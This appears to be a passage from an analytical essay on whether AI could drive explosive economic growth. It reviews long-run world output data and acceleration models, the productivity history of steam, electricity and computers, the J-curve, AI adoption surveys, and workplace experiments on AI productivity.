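The simulations depend on assumptions about machines that do not exist yet. History provides a separate check, because world output has already doubled many times. For thousands of years the doublings came faster and faster, but they stopped speeding up about fifty years ago. People who expect explosive growth cite the long acceleration, while doubters cite the period since it ended.

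### World output since 10,000 BC

Most long-run figures go back to the economist Angus Maddison, who spent much of his career estimating population and income per person for every region of the world back to the year 1. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, joined Maddison's figures to estimates of earlier populations, which gave him one series for gross world product (GWP). David Roodman worked at Open Philanthropy, the funder that also published Davidson's report. His series implies these growth rates and doubling times:

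| Period | GWP at the end (billions of 1990 dollars) | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 2 | 0.005% | 15,000 |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 78 | 0.07% | 950 |
| 1–1000 | 120 | 0.04% | 1,600 |
| 1000–1500 | 274 | 0.17% | 420 |
| 1500–1700 | 397 | 0.19% | 370 |
| 1700–1820 | 741 | 0.5% | 130 |
| 1820–1870 | 1,128 | 0.8% | 82 |
| 1870–1913 | 2,767 | 2.1% | 33 |
| 1913–1950 | 5,318 | 1.8% | 39 |
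| 1950–1973 | 16,009 | 4.9% | 14 |
| 1973–2000 | 36,806 | 3.1% | 22 |
| 2000–2019 | 73,640 | 3.7% | 19 |

*What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?* (November 2025) gives similar growth rates for broader periods: 0.1% a year up to 1700, 0.5% from 1700 to 1820, 1.9% by the end of the nineteenth century and 2.8% in the twentieth.

The fastest doubling in the series took 14 years, from 1959 to 1973. Since annual figures begin in 1950, the world economy has grown fastest in 1964, by about 7%. Explosive growth would be more than four times as fast.

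The early doublings also did little to raise average income, which rose only from $467 to $658 a year between the year 1 and 1700. About four-fifths of the growth in output over that period came from population growth. Since 1950, population growth has accounted for about two-fifths of output growth, and average income has risen more than fourfold.

### How uncertain the early figures are

Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, warned that for the centuries before 1820 "the documentation is weaker and the element of conjecture bigger". Even for the early twentieth century, historians reconstructed most countries' figures afterwards, because only ten countries had official estimates of national income before the Second World War.

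Almost no evidence exists for reconstructing output in the distant past. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC is a guess of 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year, Maddison's estimate of the least a person could live on. To weight his data, he borrowed error margins from a population database that climate modellers use. They are plus or minus 1% for the year 2000, 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

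Maddison's successors have greatly improved the country figures. *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) covers 169 countries up to 2022, and the number of observations from before 1820 has grown from 158 to nearly 2,800 (Our World in Data, 2025). This work has improved the world total much less. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026) covers the years 1 to 2025 but still takes its growth rates before 1820 from Maddison's own final dataset.

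Errors of this size can reverse the pattern. In Roodman's series, the economy doubled about every 950 years between 5000 BC and the year 1, and about every 830 years between then and 1500, so growth sped up slightly. If output in the year 1 was really 50% higher than he assumes, which is well within the margin of error, the doubling times become 850 and 1,230 years, meaning growth slowed down.

Even with such errors, growth must have sped up greatly at some point. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, uses an argument from the economist Lant Pritchett to show this. People below a certain income starve, so incomes cannot have grown at modern rates for long before the nineteenth century. Maddison puts average world income at $712 in 1820. If it had grown by 2% a year until then, it would have been at the $400 survival minimum around 1790 and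 below it in every earlier year. The dispute is about whether growth sped up gradually over thousands of years or in one jump.

### Why growth might speed up by itself

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for why growth accelerated gradually. For most of history the supply of land was fixed and families had more children when they had more food, so income per person stayed near subsistence. Better technology therefore led to a larger population instead of a richer one. A larger population also had more inventors, and anyone could copy their inventions. If the population doubled, ideas arrived twice as fast, so the population's growth rate doubled too.

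Each doubling in this model takes half as long as the one before, so population reaches infinity at a finite date, as technology does in some models of automated research. Kremer compared the model with population estimates going back to one million BC and found that the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to population figures for the previous 2,000 years. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, suspects they chose the date as a joke. That date has now passed. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

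Roodman applied the idea to output. His equation is

growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B*

where *Y* is GWP and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, growth is steady, and if *B* is 1, it rises in proportion to output, as population growth does in Kremer's model. Any value above 0 eventually gives infinite output. Roodman also added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention in one century affects all later ones.

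Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half and takes about two-thirds as long as the last. Starting from 2019, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years. Raising or lowering the old figures by their error margins moves the date only to 2043 or 2050. Davidson calculates in *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth* that the same model gives a 50% chance that the growth rate will reach at least 30% by 2043.

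The model already fits recent decades badly. Given the size of the world economy in 2019, Roodman's equation implies growth of about 7% a year, but the economy grew by about 3%. When Roodman fitted the model only to the years before each observation, it missed the speed of the Industrial Revolution, predicting much too little output for 1820, 1870 and 1913. It also missed the steadiness of later growth, predicting too much output for the years since 1990.

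Roodman takes the result as a sign that the economy is less stable than textbook models imply, and that another great acceleration is possible, most plausibly through AI. He does not expect infinite output. In one version of his model, where the economy also uses up natural resources, the explosion turns into a collapse.

He adds that standard theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth. Suppose an economy starts with one unit of each input, including technology, and produces one unit of output. If it doubles every input in a generation, twice the technology and twice the other inputs give four times the output. If it then invests in the same proportions, every input triples in the next generation and output rises ninefold. Economists usually get steady growth by assuming that technology or population grows at a fixed rate, whatever happens to output.

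### Growth in jumps

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the world economy has grown in separate stages, each with its own steady rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted three such stages to two million years of world output. In his 2000 revision, output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting economy, every 909 years in the farming economy and every 6.3 years in the industrial economy. Growth sped up more than a hundredfold from each stage to the next. Another jump of similar size would make output double every one to two weeks.

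This forecast uses just three past jumps. The first was from the slow growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters, so it did not start from an economy, and Hanson accepts that brain size is not directly comparable with output. The figure for industry is also a projection. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he believed that the economy was halfway through its change to the industrial mode and would keep speeding up. Instead, the next doubling took 19 years. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as one of the two earlier modes, the next jump would have come in 1976 or 1996, depending on the mode.

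Hanson's account is still useful for the idea that a fast-growing activity can exist for a long time within a slow-growing economy before anyone notices it in total output. Farming populations grew for several thousand years before farming made up most of the world economy.

Davidson drew on both the long acceleration of growth and its recent steadiness. He notes that, in Roodman's data, world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500. A simple projection, in which the time needed shrinks by the same factor again, has the third rise, from 3% to 30%, taking about 40 years. Growth did not reach 30% by the middle of the twentieth century, as this projection implies.

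Davidson uses the figures more cautiously, giving more weight to the recent record when forecasting the near future and to the long record when forecasting 2100. He argues that a little over a century of steady growth is too short to rule out another increase in the growth rate. That is a reasonable argument that an increase is possible, but it is little help for estimating how likely one is in any given decade.

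### Whether the smooth curve is real

The main challenge to the smooth curve came from Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Garfinkel found that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC apparently all derive from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also found that newer archaeological data, which use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a measure of population, were "at least weakly in tension" with steady acceleration. He concluded that one jump around the Industrial Revolution explains the record at least as well, which gives less reason to expect another growth explosion.

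Garfinkel raised two further problems for Kremer's theory. Estimating one of its main parameters from more recent data can give a model in which growth no longer accelerates towards infinity. He also thinks, based on his reading about the history of farming, that the theory exaggerates how much of early growth came from new ideas.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted much of the criticism of the data in a comment. He agreed that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for the year 1 would erase the apparent acceleration before 1500. But he pointed out that growth clearly sped up in the centuries after 1500, the only period with good data, and that a theory of separate jumps fits those centuries poorly, even though it has more adjustable numbers and so should fit better. He also distrusted the radiocarbon data, because the remains a society leaves behind change when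 its way of life does.

In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in exact proportion to output (*B* = 1). Any positive *B*, including Roodman's estimate of 0.55, implies that output becomes infinite in finite time. Roodman was open to the idea of separate jumps and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past. But he noted that if Hanson's pattern continued, each jump would come sooner than the last and bring faster growth, which also leads to infinite output in finite time.

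Other groups have found a similar pattern, but their work adds little evidence. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses a series by the economist Brad DeLong and reports that growth rose roughly in line with the size of the economy. DeLong derived his early figures from the same few population estimates, so his series cannot independently confirm them. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the fit "reasonable (though ambiguous)". That is a fair summary for the period since 1500, but nobody knows whether the pattern held before then.

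### Three points or ten times

Benjamin Jones accepts that growth has accelerated but not what Davidson infers from it. A ratio such as "tenfold" depends on the starting rate. If ancient growth was 0.3%, it has risen tenfold; if it was 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold; and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. In every case, the rise is about three percentage points. There is no historical example of a rise of anything like thirty points.

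He also tries to show how extreme 30% annual growth would be. After 25 years, people would be roughly 1,000 times richer (exactly 30% a year gives about 700 times). Americans now earn about 100 times the starvation income, so all of human progress so far amounts to between six and seven doublings. Growing 30% a year for 25 years would add nine or ten more.

Davidson replied with an imaginary argument between two economists in 1600. One notes that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%, and does not rule out 3%. The other answers that growth has risen by only about 0.3 points in all of history, and that 3% would fit centuries of progress into a decade. The second economist's argument sounds sensible but turned out to be wrong. Davidson conceded that the ratio is sensitive to the ancient growth rate and said he would rely on it less. He would also count only rates that lasted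 for several doublings, which excludes the near-zero rates that make the ratio meaningless.

Both are partly right. The imaginary debate shows that a lack of precedent cannot prove 30% growth impossible, but it doesn't make such growth likely. People in 1600 could have imagined many other unprecedented things that never happened. Whether 30% growth is likely depends on what AI can do, which we can't learn from past growth rates.

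Economists disagree about how quickly an economy can replace its existing technology. Jones observes that aircraft needed airports, supply chains and trained pilots, and put stables and coach drivers out of business. Moving to technology a thousand times more productive would require a larger change in far less time. The owners and workers who stood to lose would try to block it, as they do at ordinary growth rates. Most people live in countries that have still not managed to use technologies that already exist.

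Davidson answers that enormous growth would need few new inventions. Some people already spend more than $1 million a year, while average world income is about $10,000. If AI let everyone spend that much, output would rise a hundredfold, and if that took 18 years, growth would be about 30% a year. He thinks this could happen without much new infrastructure. That is hard to believe for physical goods, since billions of large houses, cars and private jets would have to be built.

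Davidson's argument is stronger for services. AI experts in law, medicine or engineering could advise everyone at once, and could guide less skilled workers through a job step by step. Where the law requires a human professional, he expects AI to do most of the work and a person to sign off on it.

### The link that broke

Growth per person in the leading countries has been steady since the late nineteenth century, although it should have sped up if more people produced more ideas and more ideas produced more people. Davidson's explanation is that around 1880 families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer led to extra people. Roodman reports that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

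Without that link, the usual theory of ideas predicts the steady growth that followed. World output kept accelerating until the early 1970s, but the populations of poorer countries were still growing faster then, and Japan and Western Europe were catching up with the United States. World population growth peaked in 1968, in the same quarter-century as world output growth.

Davidson thinks that if AI systems could do research and production as well as people, extra output would again pay for extra researchers. This loop would work much faster than the old one, because a data centre takes less time to build than a child takes to grow up.

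This is the best historical argument for explosive growth. It does not need accurate ancient figures or a smooth growth curve, but it does require AI to replace people in nearly all the work that the loop depends on. That has never happened, so the record cannot show whether it will. Steady growth since 1880 is therefore weak evidence against explosive growth after full automation. It is much stronger evidence against explosive growth while people still do the essential work, because computers, electricity and many other inventions arrived in that period without raising the leading countries' growth rate for long.

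### The fastest growth of single countries

The world average hides much faster growth in some countries. These are the clearest cases, from Maddison's estimates for Japan, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis for the United States, and the World Bank for the others:

| Country and years | Average growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Main sources of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1950–1973 | 9% | 8 | Foreign technology, high saving |
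| South Korea, 1963–1991 | 10% | 7 | Foreign technology, high saving, exports |
| China, 1978–2011 | 10% | 7 | The same, and workers leaving farms |
| United States, 1939–1944 | 14% | 5 | Idle workers and factories, war orders |
| Guyana, 2019–2024 | 40% | 2 | Newly found oil, foreign investment |

**East Asia.** Japan, South Korea and China could buy or copy machines and methods that richer countries had taken a century to develop. They also saved a great deal, which let them build factories quickly. In China, hundreds of millions of people moved from farms to jobs where they produced more. Official figures probably overstate China's growth somewhat. Growth slowed in each country as the gap with richer countries narrowed.

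AI workers could play the role of the farm workers who moved to factories, and AI advisers could help poorer countries adopt existing technology sooner. But the United States has no richer country to copy, so AI would have to invent new technology there, while South Korea could import it. Growth of 10% a year for three decades is about the best any large country has managed, even with a century of other people's inventions to draw on. Amodei's forecast of 10–20% is demanding because it implies at least that pace in an economy already at the technological frontier.

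During the Second World War, American output nearly doubled between 1939 and 1944, growing by about 19% in 1942. The Depression had left a lot of unused capacity. Unemployment fell from about 17% to just over 1% over those five years, and the government bought what the new workers produced. In early 1942, car makers switched from civilian cars to military vehicles and aircraft. This is some evidence against Jones's worry about adjustment costs, since a large economy was reorganised in a couple of years when nearly everyone agreed on the goal.

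The wartime surge ended once the idle workers had jobs, and output fell by about 12% in 1946 as war orders stopped. Households gained much less than output grew, because most of the extra output was for the war. Millions of AI workers would resemble the unemployed of 1939 in that firms could suddenly put them to work. But factories and power stations also stood partly idle in 1939, while AI companies today are short of chips and electricity. AI also would not provide a guaranteed buyer for the extra output, as the war did.

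**Oil economies.** Guyana, a country of about 800,000 people, began pumping offshore oil in December 2019. Its output grew by more than 60% in 2022 and was about five times as large in 2024 as in 2019. Equatorial Guinea's output grew by about 150% in 1997, after oil was discovered there. Foreign companies supplied the money, ships and engineers, and the rest of the world bought the oil, so neither country had to build an industrial economy first or find customers at home. Such a surge doesn't guarantee lasting growth. Equatorial Guinea's output has shrunk in most years since 2013.

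AI could plausibly do the same for a small country that let foreign firms build many data centres or automated factories there. Much of the income would go to the foreign owners, as it does with oil, so the country's people would gain less than the rise in its GDP. The world has no outside investors or customers, so it can grow at such rates only if a fast-growing industry builds most of its own equipment and keeps finding uses for what it makes.

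Christiano's comment on Garfinkel describes how that could look in the figures. If an automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, it would add about 5 percentage points to growth by the time it made up 10% of world output, and about 10 points a year or two later. It would barely show in world statistics until shortly before growth became faster than in any year on record.

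## What steam, electricity and computers did to productivity

Earlier technologies also spread for years before much effect appeared in national statistics. The best-studied are steam engines, electric motors and computers, which economists call general-purpose technologies because they kept improving for decades and found uses in almost every industry. Each eventually raised growth across the whole economy, but by less than two percentage points a year, and the largest gains came decades after the invention.

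### Crediting growth to one technology

Growth accounting splits an economy's growth into the parts that came from more capital, more labour and better technology. Economists multiply the growth of capital and labour by the share of national income each earns, and attribute the remaining growth to total factor productivity (TFP). Nicholas Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003) gives figures for Britain between 1831 and 1873, when output grew by 2.4% a year. Capital grew by about 2.25% a year and earned 40% of income, so it contributed 0.9 percentage points. Labour grew by 1.25% a year and earned 60%, so it contributed 0.75 points. The remaining 0.75 points were TFP growth, which also includes any errors in measuring capital and labour.

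Economists estimate how much of this growth came from one technology by adding two products. The first is the share of income earned by the technology's equipment, multiplied by the growth of that equipment per worker. The second is the share of output that comes from making or running the technology, multiplied by TFP growth in that industry. Between 1850 and 1870, for example, British railways earned profits worth 2.1% of GDP, and railway capital per worker grew by 5.9% a year, which gives 0.12 percentage points. Railway services made up 4% of output, and the railways' TFP grew by 3.5% a year, which adds 0.14 points, for a total contribution of about 0.26 points a year.

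Young technologies hardly affect growth because they earn a small share of national income. If one type of machine earns 0.1% of national income, doubling the number of those machines in a single year adds only 0.1 percentage points to growth.

The sum also leaves out spillovers, which are gains that a technology brings to people who did not pay its maker for them, as when a manufacturer learns to run a better factory because rail deliveries are reliable. Economists have no good way to measure spillovers, so these gains end up in general TFP. The sum also doesn't show how much slower growth would have been without the technology. Without railways, investors might have dug more canals or invested less.

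### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but as late as 1830 Britain got no more power from steam than from waterwheels. Its engines then supplied 160,000 horsepower and made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. They supplied 2 million horsepower by 1870 and nearly 10 million by 1907. Crafts estimated how much steam added to the yearly growth of output per worker, in percentage points:

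| Period | Steam engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Crafts (2004) estimates that steam's contribution to British productivity growth peaked about a century after Watt's invention, when it accounted for roughly a third of the growth in output per worker. Over the full 150 years studied, steam raised output per worker by a little under a quarter.

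The main reason for the delay was that early engines burned too much coal. Producing the same amount of power took 30 pounds of coal before Watt, 12.5 with his engine, 5 with the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 by the early twentieth. In a Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but £8 in 1870. High-pressure engines needed stronger boilers, and textile mills could not get economical ones until the 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used practically none.

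Railways spread much faster. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the capital invested in railways equalled 30% of GDP. Even at its height, this construction added only about a quarter of a percentage point to yearly growth.

Spillovers could make steam more important than these figures suggest, particularly after 1850, when better engines let manufacturers build larger factories closer together. Even with spillovers, steam is unlikely to have transformed growth early on, because historians have found that the main advances in textile machinery were first developed for other kinds of power.

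### Electricity

Power stations were running in New York and London by 1881. In 1900 there was still little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to an account in History News Network. Around 1990 the economic historian Paul David, in *Computer and Dynamo* (a dynamo is an electric generator), used this delay to explain why computers had done so little for productivity.

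A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts and belts that drove every machine. Owners stacked the machines on several floors around the engine to keep the shafts short. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. Others used a "group drive", in which each motor turned a shorter shaft for a few machines. Both methods saved some fuel but left the work mostly unchanged.

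The large gains came from the "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Once machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, owners could arrange them in the order of the work, in light single-storey buildings. Materials moved through the plant faster, and workers could alter one department without stopping the others. Devine (1983) concluded in *From Shafts to Wires* that the resulting rise in output per unit of capital and labour mattered more than the energy saved.

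Owners were slow to rebuild their factories because replacing "still serviceable" plants was unprofitable, according to David, who is quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Grid electricity also did not become much cheaper until the 1910s. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that electric motors supplied just over half of the power in American factories in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

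In the 1920s, total factor productivity (TFP) in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year, after about three decades below 1%. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing. David and Wright attribute the gains only partly to electricity. Wages also rose sharply when the United States closed its borders to mass immigration from Europe, which gave firms a strong reason to use labour better. In the early 1920s, an hour of factory labour cost 50–70% more than a decade earlier, after allowing for general inflation.

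American factories in the 1920s are the best precedent for a technology that changes almost a whole sector at once. Their total factor productivity (TFP) grew at close to 6% a year, the rate a whole economy would need to grow by 10% a year. But TFP in the private economy rose by only 22% over the decade, or 2% a year, because farms, shops and offices improved much more slowly. After 1929, TFP growth in manufacturing fell back to about 2% a year.

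### Computers

In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer revolution was visible everywhere except in the productivity data, an observation that became known as the Solow paradox. Firms had been buying computers for decades, yet output per hour in American business had grown by only about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s.

Oliner and Sichel (1994) argued that the productivity paradox was mostly an illusion because computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter much. Computer hardware earned about 1% of American business income between 1974 and 1995, so even if hardware per hour worked had grown by 30% a year, it would have added only 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Crafts made the same point about steam, which took until the third quarter of the nineteenth century to reach the share of capital that information technology had in the 1980s.

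The gains from computers arrived in the mid-1990s. Productivity growth more than doubled between 1995 and 2003 and then returned to roughly its old rate, according to *The Recent Rise and Fall of Rapid Productivity Growth* (Fernald and Wang, 2015). *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) breaks the surge down by source. In the table, IT covers hardware, software and communications equipment, and all figures are percentage points a year.

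| Contribution to growth in output per hour | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using and making IT | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| TFP in the rest of business | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

The direct contribution of IT doubled, and TFP in the rest of business rose by about as much, probably in part because of spillovers from IT. Fernald and Wang found that the industries that made IT produced more than half of all TFP growth in the late 1990s, although they were only 5% of the economy. In the early 2000s the gains moved to industries that used IT heavily, such as wholesale trade and telecommunications. Retailers and others had spent years reorganising around computers before the results came.

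Both kinds of gain faded before the financial crisis of 2008, so the crisis cannot have caused the slowdown. Fernald and Wang think firms had already made the easiest improvements. Once a retailer has rebuilt its supply chain around computers, it can only refine it. Chip production also moved abroad, which shrank the part of the American economy where technology was improving fastest. In the computer revolution's best period, US output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year for about nine years.

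### Predictions made at the time

People have both overestimated and underestimated what computers would do for productivity. Solow's remark encouraged the view that they did little, but productivity growth doubled within a decade. David's comparison with the dynamo, which implied that the gains were still coming, proved much more accurate.

Enthusiasts then assumed that the surge would last. In 1997 Wired published *The Long Boom*, in which Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden wrote that the world economy might eventually double every dozen years, which would take growth of about 6% a year. From 2000 to 2019 it grew at a rate that would double it about every 19 years.

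Professional forecasters were more cautious but made a similar mistake. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) correctly identified IT as a main cause of the productivity revival while it was happening, but forecasters were slower to see that the revival had ended. In 2007, about three years after it ended, leading forecasters still expected American output per hour to grow by an average of 2.3% a year, according to a later tabulation by Byrne and colleagues. It grew by less than 1.6% a year between 2004 and 2012, and by 2013 the average forecast had fallen to 1.9%.

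In 2017 the consulting firm Accenture made a forecast about AI that is now old enough to check. It predicted that AI could raise American growth from 2.6% to 4.6% a year by 2035. It also said that AI would let Singapore's economy double in 13 years instead of 22 (Lee, 2026, *Artificial intelligence could double Singapore's annual growth rate by 2035*). Accenture sells advice on adopting new technology, so it had a commercial interest in the subject.

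Accenture's prediction has nine years left to run, so it has not failed. But American growth averaged about 2.5% a year from 2017 to 2024, very close to the rate Accenture expected without AI. Singapore grew by about 5% in both 2024 and 2025, but much of the boost came from selling electronics to the world's AI industry, whereas Accenture had predicted that Singapore's own workers would become 41% more productive by using AI.

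### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, offers a further explanation for the delays. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to redesign its work, retrain staff and reorganise its data. These investments pay off later, but national statistics mostly do not count them as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are investing and too high when the investments pay off. On a graph it dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

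Suppose a firm with 100 workers spends two years redesigning how it works:

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning the work | Goods made | Goods plus value of the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 110 | 110 |

Measured output per worker falls by 10% in the second year and jumps by 22% in the fourth. Counting the redesign work, the workers produce as much in years two and three as they did before, and the true gain in year four is 10%. Part of that 10% is a return on the two years of redesign, like the return on a new machine.

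Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting such hidden investment in computers and software would raise the level of American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. That is a fraction of a percentage point a year over the decades in which firms adopted computers.

The J-curve might therefore hide some early gains from AI, but it could not hide explosive growth for long. Uncounted investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising as a share of output. If the economy grew by 10% a year while statistics showed 2%, after three years about a fifth of everything produced would have to be uncounted redesign and training. Firms could not move that many people to this work unnoticed.

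### Whether AI will be as slow

The delay between an invention and its productivity gains has roughly shortened over time. Crafts puts it at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, and about 25 years passed between the first microprocessor and the productivity surge of the 1990s. Extending this trend to AI would be rash, because the dates depend on which invention is counted as the start, and David and Wright warned in 1999 against predicting the future path of computers from the history of the dynamo. The causes of the delays are a better guide to how soon AI might raise productivity.

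Steam engines were too inefficient for most uses until about 1850, which delayed their effect on productivity. AI is improving far faster than steam engines did, so this delay should be shorter. Electricity required new factories, but office workers can use AI on the computers they already have. Robots that replace factory workers may still need new layouts, as electric motors did. Computers raised productivity only after firms reorganised, and there is little reason to think AI will be different.

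People have certainly taken up AI quickly. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, the Harvard Gazette (2024) reported. The internet had reached 20% after two years and the personal computer 20% after three. Bick, Blandin and Deming, the economists who ran the survey, found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that use at work had also spread faster than the personal computer did. By May 2026, 62% of Americans used generative AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

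These comparisons are somewhat biased in AI's favor, because a personal computer cost thousands of dollars in the early 1980s, whereas anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. Trying it also doesn't mean relying on it. Only about a quarter of users in the Stanford figures use AI every day, and recent surveys disagree about whether use at work is still rising.

About 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, compared with 41% of workers, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). Survey wording explains some of the gap. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues note that the main American survey long asked only about AI used in producing goods and services, and that about five times as many European firms use AI for any business purpose as use it for production. Similarly, in the early years of electricity, a factory might have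 had electric lamps in the office and a steam engine driving the machines.

Fast adoption does not guarantee fast productivity growth. British factories started using electric power later than American ones but caught up by the end of the 1930s. Yet total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, far below the American rate of the 1920s. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to American managers' experience of high-wage production and to the larger supply of high school graduates in the United States.

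The same seems to hold for management today. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used AI in their jobs, compared with 32% in six European countries. Bick and colleagues found that workers use AI more when their employer encourages it and provides the tools, while training made no clear difference. Differences in occupation, industry, firm size and demographics statistically account for 55% of the average gap between the United States and Europe. With differences in encouragement added, these factors account for nearly all of it. This is a correlation, and firms may encourage AI most where it is most useful, but the pattern suggests that managers' decisions affect adoption more than training does.

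American workers in the survey reported that AI saved them an average of 2.3% of their work time, counting those who don't use it. If they turned all of that time into extra output, AI would have added about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the three years since ChatGPT's release, nearly as much as IT contributed a year between 1974 and 1995. However, people are poor judges of how much time they save, and some will spend it on longer breaks.

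AI also differs from earlier technologies because it can do some of the work of its own adoption. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, draft new procedures and answer employees' questions about them. This should shorten delays caused by technical work. It helps less when the obstacle is a union contract, a manager who does not want to reorganise a department or a regulator who has to approve a drug. In their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe research suggesting that even a large supply of AI "geniuses" would be underused at first, because managers are slow to change workflows that were designed not to need geniuses.

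AI could also speed up research. An IMF article (2025) calls AI "a new method of invention" as well as a general-purpose technology. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argued that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was a new method of invention rather than rapid short-run productivity growth. His comparison supports a large long-run effect but not a fast one, since British total factor productivity grew by only about 0.3% a year between 1780 and 1831.

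Growth accounting gives the strongest reason to think that AI might break the pattern. Between 1996 and 2001, IT equipment and software earned 6.3% of American business income and grew by about 16% a year per hour worked, so they added one percentage point to annual labor productivity growth. If AI equipment and software grew at the same rate, they would have to earn half of all income to add eight points. If they grew by 50% a year, they would still have to earn 16%.

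No earlier general-purpose technology competed for a share of income close to the 60% that goes to workers. Steam engines mostly replaced waterwheels and horses, and electric motors replaced steam engines, so each competed for the small share spent on power. A technology that does people's jobs would compete for the workers' share, so its contribution to growth could be proportionally larger. The computer boom is a reasonable guide to the size of AI's effect if AI mainly helps people do their present jobs better. If AI replaces most of those jobs, the history of steam and electricity offers little guidance about what would follow.

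## From experiments on single tasks to the whole economy

Economists can directly measure how much AI helps people with their current jobs. They randomly assign some workers to use AI, have the others do the same tasks without it, and compare speed and quality. Most of the low forecasts start from experiments like these and multiply the result by the share of the economy that AI could affect.

### What the experiments found

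Measured productivity gains from AI vary a lot between studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that experts write for governments, reports typical gains of 20-60% in controlled studies and 15-30% in experiments in real workplaces.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested 13 language models with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each person did a task from their own profession, such as revising a financial report, either without AI or with one of the models. The average task took 26 minutes. A finished task paid $15, plus another $15 if expert graders scored it at least 5 out of 7. People with AI worked faster, which raised their base pay per minute by 81%, and their average grade was 3.9, compared with 3.3 for people without AI. With bonuses included, they earned 146% more per minute.

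Most of this gain came from analysis and writing, where AI added $1.58 a minute. On tasks that required several steps in other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, AI added only $0.34, too little to distinguish from chance. Participants had only a basic chat window, so the experiment probably understates the abilities of current AI agents, which operate other software themselves. But it may overstate the gains for people who already know their work well.

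METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, studied 16 experienced software developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

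In August 2025 METR (2026) began a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers could use the latest tools, including the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with a margin of error from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out zero effect.

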